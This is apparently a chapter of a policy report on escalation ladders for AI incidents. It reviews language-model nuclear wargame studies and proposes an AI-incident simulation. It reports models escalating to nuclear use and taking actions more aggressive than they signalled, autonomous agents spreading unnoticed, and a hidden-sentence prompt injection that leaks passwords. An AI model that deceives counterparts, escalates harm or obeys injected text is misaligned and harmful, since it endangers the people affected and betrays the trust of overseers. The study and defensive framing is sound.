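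4. They rate each capability against each scenario. Does it meet a need? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. They apply a decision rule to the ratings.

The invented break-in would be a cyber scenario in which nobody intended an attack, access is concentrated and an AI acts on its own. Changing the answer about intent makes it a deliberate operation with otherwise similar features. The method varies facts systematically, much as an exercise organiser does between groups, but a team rates the scenarios on paper.

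A decision rule says when a capability counts in a scenario:

| Rule | What the capability must do |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need, score at least 2 for effectiveness and avoid the worst side effects |
| Decisive only | Score 3 for effectiveness and avoid the worst side effects |
| Do no harm | Score at least 2 for effectiveness, with the lowest level of side effects |
| Load-bearing | Score at least 2 for effectiveness and have no realistic substitute |
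| Worst case | Meet the load-bearing rule in scenarios that threaten human survival |

The team then counts the share of scenarios in which each capability passes. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start with these two capabilities before ministers agree on how much risk to accept. The term "no-regret" is used loosely here, because a capability can rank first and still fail the rule in some scenarios.

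The ranking changed under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met the rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. Coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one. Containment, though needed less often, can stop the harm. A government that bought only the most widely useful capabilities might therefore be well organised but unable to shut down an AI system.

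Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a state had an independent 95% chance of being able to use each one, its chance of being able to use all 12 would be only 54%. The ratings also suggested that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities before a crisis, because they usually could not improvise them during one.

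These results illustrate the method but rest on too little data to guide a budget. The team's own members did the rating, and they had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, each at most twice. A complete table with 28 scenarios would need 1,820 comparisons from every rater. Many ratings are informed guesses, because no state has ever tried to contain an AI model that was copying itself. Only seven scenarios threaten human survival, so one changed judgement can shift a capability's score by 14 percentage points under the worst-case rule.

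Mengesha and colleagues also do not specify what a particular government can already do or when it should use a capability. Exercises could help with the second gap. Organisers could run every group through the same incident, give only half of them a tested power to isolate a cloud region, and record when each group decides to act.

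## Crisis simulations played by language models

Organisers of crisis exercises can seldom find enough groups of officials to test the effect of a single fact. With a language model, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one sentence of the briefing between runs. The model also writes out its reasoning before each choice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of this reasoning from 21 simulated nuclear crises, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. He acknowledges that such text may justify a choice instead of explaining what produced it.

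Researchers run crisis simulations with language models to predict what people would do, and to test models that may advise officials. Prediction requires evidence that models behave like people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that models imitate people only to a limited extent, for instance when they answer surveys. Testing a model as an adviser doesn't require it to behave like a person, but the test should use the same model and instructions that the officials use.

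Armed forces are already buying AI advisers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts that include Defense Llama, a model for military planning, and Thunderforge, a trial of AI agents that draft plans and play wargames. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that models already shape strategists' discussions, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

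### The wargames of 2024

Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Some games led to arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear use.

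Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. Such comparisons with people are still unusual, and the main studies of 2026 do not include one.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

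In each turn, both models went through the same steps separately:

1. They assessed the situation and judged how well the opponent's past messages had matched its actions.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

Both actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose them from a 30-rung ladder adapted from Kahn's. It had eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. The models saw a description of each rung but not its numerical value. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three rungs. Only the state that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

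| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In the simulated crises, Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a less severe choice into a more severe one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, so threats seldom made the other side back down.

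The most widely quoted result is that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear weapons, but accounts of it differ. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give the same percentage for nuclear signalling. Payne's count includes every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, but two of the higher rungs are only threats or preparations. A model that threatened cities without firing a weapon is therefore counted as having used tactical weapons, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower than 95%.

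Separating signals from actions also made it possible to measure deception. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 60% to 70% of its more aggressive actions went beyond what it had announced. If governments behaved this way, a rival's honest warnings about minor AI incidents would be weak evidence of its honesty in a serious one.

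### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the state with more territory won. GPT-5.2's results differed most between the two formats. It lost all four of its open-ended matches against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended matches against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

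In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 signalled escalation on turn 18 and then held back. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. Gemini had inferred from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would keep to conventional forces. An adviser that seems cautious in ordinary tests may therefore give very different advice when a deadline approaches.

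But Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and he concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Some of the deadline stories strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

The best evidence comes from a contest over mineral deposits, whose briefing did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in both of its games. Even in this contest, though, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything.

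### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Asking a model single questions makes it easier to change one thing at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis, and there are 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the American military.

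The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The main results there were:

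- Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of responses (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses.
- All five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.
- The average share of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States.
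- Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

The disagreement between runs is a practical problem for anyone who asks a model for advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once will probably not see that answer, and an official who asks five separate times will still miss it about a third of the time. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often.

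The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Some may reflect real policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The pattern varies between tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier evaluation in which the United States was among the countries that models played most aggressively, but in the benchmark it had the lowest average rate.

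Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other decisions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### The same decision in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so Beta could not go above 8, full-scale war. Nine rounds of history were fixed, and each model decided only the last round. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation.

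The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran it in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, situation and language. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a launch for three of the models.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English / Japanese | GPT-5.2, English / Japanese |
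|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Level | 93% / 17% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning already | 40% / 0% | 53% / 13% | 100% / 97% |

All three Claude models that Touchent tested launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was already winning. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. When Alpha was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French run and 53% of English runs, so English did not always produce the most launches.

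In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Alpha was winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Because the prompt was the same, a faulty translation cannot explain the difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about the atomic bombings may have shaped the model's associations, but he could not inspect the training data.

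Telling Claude to do its analysis in English also raised its launch rate in the English runs from 40% to more than 80%. An agency that added such a line for clarity could change the advice it receives without realising it.

### How far the results apply to real crises

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies from 2026, and its behaviour differed greatly between them.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
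|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | The rival can retaliate, and there is usually another turn | "Limited nuclear use" or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Losing on the last turn is final | The same level or higher in all games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five options | Nuclear use in less than 2% of responses |
| Touchent | Last round against an opponent that cannot retaliate | A launch in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on position and language |

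Percentages from long games and from single questions are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to escalate and a single question offers only one. Nobody could use either kind to calculate how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Some results with newer models differ from those of 2024. Payne's models formed different and often accurate views of their opponents, whereas, according to Payne, the models in Lamparth and colleagues' study could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. GPT-5.2 often showed restraint in the open-ended games. Results still depend on wording and still vary between runs for unexplained reasons. The tests differ too much to show how far the models have improved, and developers have released newer models since then.

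Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. This let him study their reasoning, but it also removed the refusals, a safeguard that an official might encounter. His launch rates therefore only cover models that had agreed to play.

Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of responses on escalation and 39% in the other areas. In arms control, every model that chose it proposed cooperation with conditions, an option missing from the original choice between cooperating and refusing. Some of the refusals in the main test may therefore have come from models that would have cooperated with conditions.

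Payne's menu included concessions, but his rules discouraged them. The state that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so two leaders could not trade concessions that left both better off. Payne suggests that models may be reluctant to give in because of their training or out of concern for their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result.

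In these games, one model usually decides for a whole country. A real leader has advisers who disagree, lawyers who object, allies who ask questions and officers who may refuse an order. In the spring's cargo-ship case, a senior analyst stopped the operation after rereading a report. These institutions can also make a crisis worse through delay or rivalry, so adding them to a simulation might not make it more peaceful.

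These studies are weak evidence of what governments would do, but better evidence of how models behave as advisers, because they show that small changes to a question can alter a model's recommendation. An agency would still have to test its own system with its own documents and instructions, and find out whether officials follow the system's advice. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says such simulations can also help people think about escalation.

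All these games concern states in armed or nuclear confrontation. The players know who their opponent is, so they don't have to work out whether a company's software, a criminal or a foreign government broke into a server. Apart from the accidents in Payne's games, every move is deliberate.

### An experiment for AI incidents

Epstein's game about the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is closer to an AI incident, but his study measured how consistently AI judges ruled. An experiment could study the decisions themselves by having four models play through the fictional break-in at the logistics firm.

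| Player | What it knows at first | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agent contacted an outside address, and three hours of the log are missing | Stop the test, search the logs, notify others or wait |
| Victim | An unknown intruder has read some files | Disconnect the server, keep watching, ask for help or go public |
| Regulator | Nothing until someone reports | Verify the report, warn other companies, order a shutdown or contact the foreign government |
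| Foreign government | The victim's report and its own view of the rival state | Ask for an explanation, wait, protest or retaliate |

Before each run, the organisers would randomly choose whether the break-in was an accident, an employee's misuse or a state operation. The evidence in the first hour would be the same in all three cases, so the players would have to share what they knew to find out which had happened. Players could also write their own proposals, and no one would win points for beating another country.

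An AI incident game could reuse features of earlier simulations. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, each with its own powers. A game master relays messages and settles outcomes but does not introduce events of its own. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) simulates an emergency in which each message reaches a random 70% of the agents. An AI incident game could similarly delay or lose messages, as happened to OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

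The experiment should measure:

- the time until someone contains the incident, and how far it spreads in the meantime
- the time from the developer's first evidence until the victim learns of it
- how much of what the developer knows appears in its messages
- how often the foreign government retaliates after an accident
- how accurate the foreign government's suspicions are

For the last measure, the foreign government would state on every turn the probability p it assigns to the incident being a deliberate attack. The organisers could score each estimate with (p − x)², where x is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. After an accident, an estimate of 70% scores 0.49 and one of 10% scores 0.01. The scores would show whether a warning made the government's estimates more accurate or only made the government calmer.

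As in exercises with officials, the organisers would then change one fact at a time, such as whether the two countries have a warning channel. They should also reword the briefing without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the retaliation rate as much as adding a warning channel does, the organisers have learned little about the channel. Rotating the models through the roles would help separate a model's tendencies from the demands of the role.

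The organisers would need about 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retaliation from 30% to 20%. That is feasible with models, but those runs would test only one story, so the organisers would also need many different incidents.

Officials could then play a smaller set of the same incidents. If a warning channel reduced retaliation among both models and officials, that finding would be more credible than one from either experiment alone. Giving half the teams a model as an adviser would also show whether its recommendations change the officials' decisions.

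## Where AI incidents differ from military escalation

Kahn designed his ladder for confrontations between governments, each of which could threaten, strike or stop. The break-in at the logistics firm started without any government deciding to threaten or strike, and the people best able to end it worked for a company. Military ladders still offer useful ideas for AI incidents, but seven differences affect how to design a ladder for them.

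| Difference | Military confrontation | AI incident | Consequence for the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Mostly governments and their armed forces | Developers, cloud providers, victims and governments | Each rung names who can act and whom they must tell |
| Intent | Leaders choose most moves | Often nobody chose the first move | Observable effects decide the rung, and intent is a separate question |
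| Visibility | Rivals can see a border crossing or a new weapon | Early steps may appear only in one company's logs | Rungs depend on signs that outsiders can check |
| Speed | Leaders often have hours or days | An agent can act in seconds, then go unnoticed for weeks | First measures are automatic, and deadlines state when the clock starts |
| Copying | Each new weapon takes time and material | Copies are cheap, and all of them share the same faults | The rung reflects the number of copies as well as the damage so far |
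| Geography | Territory and front lines matter | Developer, servers and victims may be in different countries | Contact lists follow the affected service as well as the map |
| Interest in stopping | Each side may gain by continuing | Most parties want the system stopped | Joint measures come early |

Companies may act without consulting their governments. Suppose the logistics firm hires contractors to break into the developer's network and delete the copied files. The firm's government did not order the break-in, but officials in the developer's country may see it as a foreign attack. A ladder of responses should therefore list which countermeasures victims need official permission to take.

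The lack of intent changes what managing escalation means. Stein (2023) distinguishes two uses of the term: putting circuit breakers into a partly mechanical process that grows out of the friction of war, and following a deliberate strategy to limit a conflict. While an agent is the only one acting, responders mainly need circuit breakers. Once a foreign government has noticed the incident, responders also need a strategy, even if the technical incident is still small.

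The shared interest in stopping a faulty system has limits. The developer wants to protect its secrets, and a rival government might want to study a captured copy of the model before deleting it. Parties that agree to stop the system may still refuse to share evidence, so a ladder should list stopping the system and sharing evidence as separate requests.

### Making rungs visible

Schelling's limits hold because both sides can recognise them, but some escalation is so gradual that no single step stands out. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* gives the example of the American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War. The campaign was almost insignificant at first and eventually wrecked Japan's economy, although no single attack changed the terms of the war. An AI incident could escalate in a similar way if an agent gained one minor permission a day. An escalation ladder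 therefore needs a rule based on the total, such as moving up a rung once the agent holds ten permissions that nobody approved.

Rivals can also create new rungs. A student essay in The Strategy Bridge describes China and India doing this along their disputed Himalayan border. Since 1996, agreements have limited the use of firearms there, and soldiers have mostly fought unarmed or with improvised weapons, sometimes stones. Both sides can tell a brawl from a gunfight, so they can stop at a brawl. Both also regard building supply routes as escalation, because logistics are decisive at that altitude.

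Developers could do something similar by agreeing that test agents may use only registered network addresses. A victim who traced an intrusion to one of these addresses could call the developer at once, and would have reason to think that a test had gone wrong. The rule would fail if the agent routed its traffic through somebody else's computer. The Himalayan example also supports counting preparation as a rung. An agent that is collecting passwords and renting servers may not have harmed anyone yet, but these resources make it much more capable of causing harm.

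### Threats against a malfunctioning system

Much escalation theory treats a crisis as bargaining. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* explains that each side uses open or implied threats to gain as much as it can for the losses and risks it accepts, and escalates to show its resolve. For a threat to work, its target must understand it, care about the consequences and be able to change course. A program stuck in a loop meets none of these conditions, so a show of force will not slow it down.

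An agent based on a language model is a harder case because it can read a warning and may change its behavior. But its response depends on its training and instructions, so responders cannot assume it will react as a person would. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents' belief that a scorer would check for cheating seems to have added to the harm. Responders should rely on cutting off an agent's access and treat any warning to it as a supplement.

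Threats still affect the people who run the system. A foreign government's threat of sanctions may prompt an executive to approve a shutdown within minutes. If the developer has already lost control of the system, the same threat cannot produce a shutdown, but it may lead the company's lawyers to withhold the logs.

Harsher penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million fine for an incident, whether it reports the incident or the authorities discover it themselves, and there is a 30% chance that they will discover it if the developer stays silent. On average, silence costs the company $3 million and reporting costs it $10 million. Tripling the fine raises these figures to $9 million and $30 million, which makes silence even more attractive. But if the original fine falls to $1 million for companies that report within a day, reporting becomes cheaper than silence.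 The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, but it shows why a threat should come with a reward for cooperating.

### One fault in a hosted model and an open-weight model

How a developer releases a model determines which responses to an incident are possible. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download and run it.

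Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model, and a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page can make the model's agents send the page's owner every password they hold.

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The developer blocks the sentence for all customers, though attackers may reword it | The developer publishes a filter for operators to install |
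| Restrict | The developer turns off the agents' web access | The developer asks operators to disconnect their agents from the web |
| Replace | The developer moves all customers to an earlier version | The developer publishes corrected weights |
| Stop | The developer suspends the model | Download sites remove it and cloud providers suspend the copies they know about, but private copies keep running |

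If the developer of the hosted model suspends it six hours after the researcher's report, every agent that depends on it stops. The developer can also search any logs it kept to find out whose passwords leaked. The customers still have to change those passwords, and suspending the model would not delete a stolen copy.

The suspension also harms people who depend on the service. Suppose an hour without the model costs $500 for each of 9,800 ordinary users and $20,000 for each of 200 critical users, such as hospitals and ports. The total is $8.9 million an hour, and critical users bear 45% of it although they are 2% of customers. Since the fault depends on web pages, the developer could keep a version without web access running for critical users, but to do this quickly it needs to know beforehand who they are.

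A sudden withdrawal can also look like coercion. If an American company switches off a model used by hospitals in a rival state, officials there may suspect an embargo. They would be more likely to believe that the company acted for safety reasons if it suspended service to American customers at the same time and announced when it would next report on the repair.

The developer of the open-weight model may publish corrected weights just as quickly, but each operator has to install them. Suppose 1,000 organisations never do, because they miss the announcement or have built other software around the old version. Among the rest, half of those still using the faulty version replace it each week. The number of organisations with the faulty version after t weeks is then:

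N(t) = 1,000 + 9,000 × 2^(−t)

That leaves 5,500 organisations after one week, about 1,560 after four weeks and about 1,010 after ten. People may also have modified the model, and each modified version may need its own repair.

The developer of a hosted model can repair a fault before explaining it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to announce the fault publicly to reach operators it does not know, and attackers will read the same announcement. It could warn the largest operators privately a few days earlier, though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

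Open weights also have advantages in an emergency. No single company can cut off every user, a hospital can choose when to update, and outsiders can examine and repair the model themselves. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model it could run itself. For most faults, these benefits may well outweigh the slower repair. But if a fault could help someone kill thousands of people, it matters more that no one can stop every copy. The main decision point is then the release, so a developer should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering a model it can withdraw.

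### Criticisms of ladders within military thought

Ladders have critics even when both sides are states. One objection is that crises skip rungs or reach them late. Georgetown Security Studies Review compared Kahn's rungs with the war in Ukraine and found a few such cases. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only on the day Russian troops invaded (rung 12), apparently to avoid escalation and give Moscow no pretext.

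People also disagree about which actions count as escalation. North Vietnamese forces used neutral Laos and Cambodia extensively before American forces launched major operations there, yet RAND notes that many people, even in the United States, saw the American operations as a significant escalation. Kahn's rungs can be vague too. According to The Strategy Bridge, his "show of force" covers everything from sponsored terrorist attacks to artillery duels, and he never explained how rungs appear or disappear.

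A ladder may also suggest more control than leaders have. In a study of measures short of war, RAND calls linear escalation an old and unrealistic idea that American strategy is still based on. The United States relied on unspoken thresholds for war, and rivals stretched them or acted just below them, as Russia did in Crimea. A company could exploit a reporting threshold in the same way, for example by recording one large incident as several small ones.

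Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that Kahn's ladder relied on doubtful expectations of proportionate responses and a shared understanding of deterrence. She proposes the metaphor of a wormhole, a sudden opening through which rivals could pass from low-level hostility to a strategic crisis without meaning to. She describes three ways this could happen:

- Disinformation pushes leaders into hasty action or destroys public trust in their decisions.
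- States use the same satellites, sensors and communications for conventional and nuclear operations, so a rival's attack on them could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.
- A crisis breaks out suddenly among regional nuclear powers.

An AI agent could cause such a jump while pursuing something else. If it enters a communications network to use the computers there, and the network also carries missile warnings, a minor intrusion could immediately become a nuclear alarm. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes two related dangers: a state may mistake spying for an attack, and malicious software may spread by accident from non-nuclear systems to nuclear ones. A ladder can allow for jumps by listing systems for which incidents must always be reported, as the World Health Organization does for certain diseases. But such a list would help attackers choose targets. If governments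 kept it secret, companies might not realise that their agents had entered a listed system.

Hersman's metaphor explains why a jump is possible, but not when to expect one. She describes widespread disinformation and air strikes by both countries in the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, yet it ended without a larger war. India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, but two American defence officials said that a count had found none missing. Hersman suggests that incompatible accounts of victory may have let both governments stop without the political damage of defeat. She considers this a shaky basis for stability that may only have delayed the next crisis.

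Kahn's defenders answer that he meant the ladder as an aid to thinking. Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009) quotes the preface to *On Escalation*, where he calls his methods "propaedeutic and heuristic", meaning that they introduce a subject and help people discover things about it. His earlier report, *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Kahn, 1963), shows why he thought such aids were necessary. It lists six ways that American analysts thought a thermonuclear war might start. Inadvertent war during a tense crisis was the most likely, and a calculated Soviet strike in normal times came fifth. Yet by a rough estimate, about 90% of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to the Soviet strike. Kahn gave scenarios and war games some of the credit for correcting this. The example shows how a list of possible steps can be useful even if no crisis follows it in order.

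Georgetown Security Studies Review concludes that the escalation ladder holds up when analysts adapt it to the conflict. This defence makes the ladder difficult to test, because if analysts treat every skipped rung as just a reason to adapt it, no crisis could show that it is wrong. A fairer test would be to give a ladder to half the teams in an exercise and compare how many useful options teams find with and without it.

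The defence is also weaker for ladders that have legal force. Putting two rungs in the wrong order does little harm in a teaching aid, but it can delay help when each rung triggers a shutdown or a duty to report. A ladder for AI incidents should therefore let responders start at any rung without first completing the measures below it.

### What cyber conflict suggests

Cyber conflict is the closest comparison because it also involves software, hidden causes and privately owned networks. War on the Rocks gives two reasons why deterrence works poorly there. Victims may not identify an attacker quickly or confidently enough to respond. A state also cannot demonstrate a cyberweapon the way it would test a missile, because rivals might then fix the flaw the weapon exploits.

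*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies of real cases, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. A common explanation is that most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse. According to Erica Lonergan in a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, officials and scholars long assumed that cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, but research has begun to change that view.

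People also seem to judge cyberattacks differently when the damage is the same. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe their survey experiment in Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about a fictional attack on critical infrastructure. It was a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack, and its consequences varied in severity. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the share of respondents willing to retaliate with air strikes was:

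- 42% after a cyberattack
- 55% after a conventional attack
- 62% after a nuclear attack

Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the difference. Respondents may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, and an attack without bombs may seem less frightening.

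The experiment recruited people through an online labour market and asked about an imagined attack, so its results cannot predict what a government would do. Public opinion may still matter, since *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that it can encourage governments to enter a conflict or discourage them from doing so. Even after the cyberattack, more than two in five respondents supported air strikes. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a foreign company's escaped AI agent causing the same deaths, to see whether people react as they do to a cyberattack.

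Respondents to another survey also favored restraint. About 52% of the 800 respondents chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted to escalate with offensive measures (The Monkey Cage, 2018).

Healey and Jervis (2020) find the record of real cyberattacks less reassuring. They see two decades of aggression ratcheting upward. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack caused physical destruction in Iran, North Korea's WannaCry disrupted British health care, and Russia's NotPetya caused havoc around the world. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, they argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. These operations can relieve pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a non-lethal option, but they can provoke a rival in an acute crisis.

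If Healey and Jervis are right, a low average risk of escalation can hide a much higher risk during crises. Suppose 990 of 1,000 cyberattacks happen in calm periods and have a 0.1% chance of leading to armed retaliation, while ten happen during acute crises and have a 10% chance. The average risk is about 0.2%, but the risk during a crisis is 50 times the average. No real figures exist for a crisis between nuclear-armed equals. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in such a crisis. Wargames between language models are too sensitive to wording to provide reliable figures.

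### Why autonomous agents may or may not change the pattern

Autonomous agents could weaken some of the reasons for restraint. If many agents share a fault, they might break into hundreds of organisations in one night, and a government that would ignore one small intrusion might not ignore hundreds. With so many victims, officials would also find it harder to keep the incident secret while they looked for a way to de-escalate. Agents that control physical equipment could cause more deaths than most past cyberattacks. A state's hackers can avoid a hospital or a nuclear network because they know what such an attack would mean, whereas an agent might enter one because it found a password.

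Other features of agents favour restraint. A government can forgive a foreign company's mistake more easily than a deliberate attack, especially if the company stops the agent and helps repair the damage. Doubt about who is responsible can also make leaders wait. Australia responded to the Medicare intrusion with inquiries, but this is only weak evidence of how rivals would behave, because Australia and the United States are allies and the damage was small.

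War on the Rocks attributes past restraint partly to the limited impact of cyber capabilities and partly to how states have used them. More capable agents could remove those limits, but governments may keep responding to intrusions without armed force. Armed retaliation therefore seems unlikely after an isolated accident that does little damage in a calm period. The record is much less reassuring about an agent that kills people or enters a military network while two nuclear powers are in a crisis.
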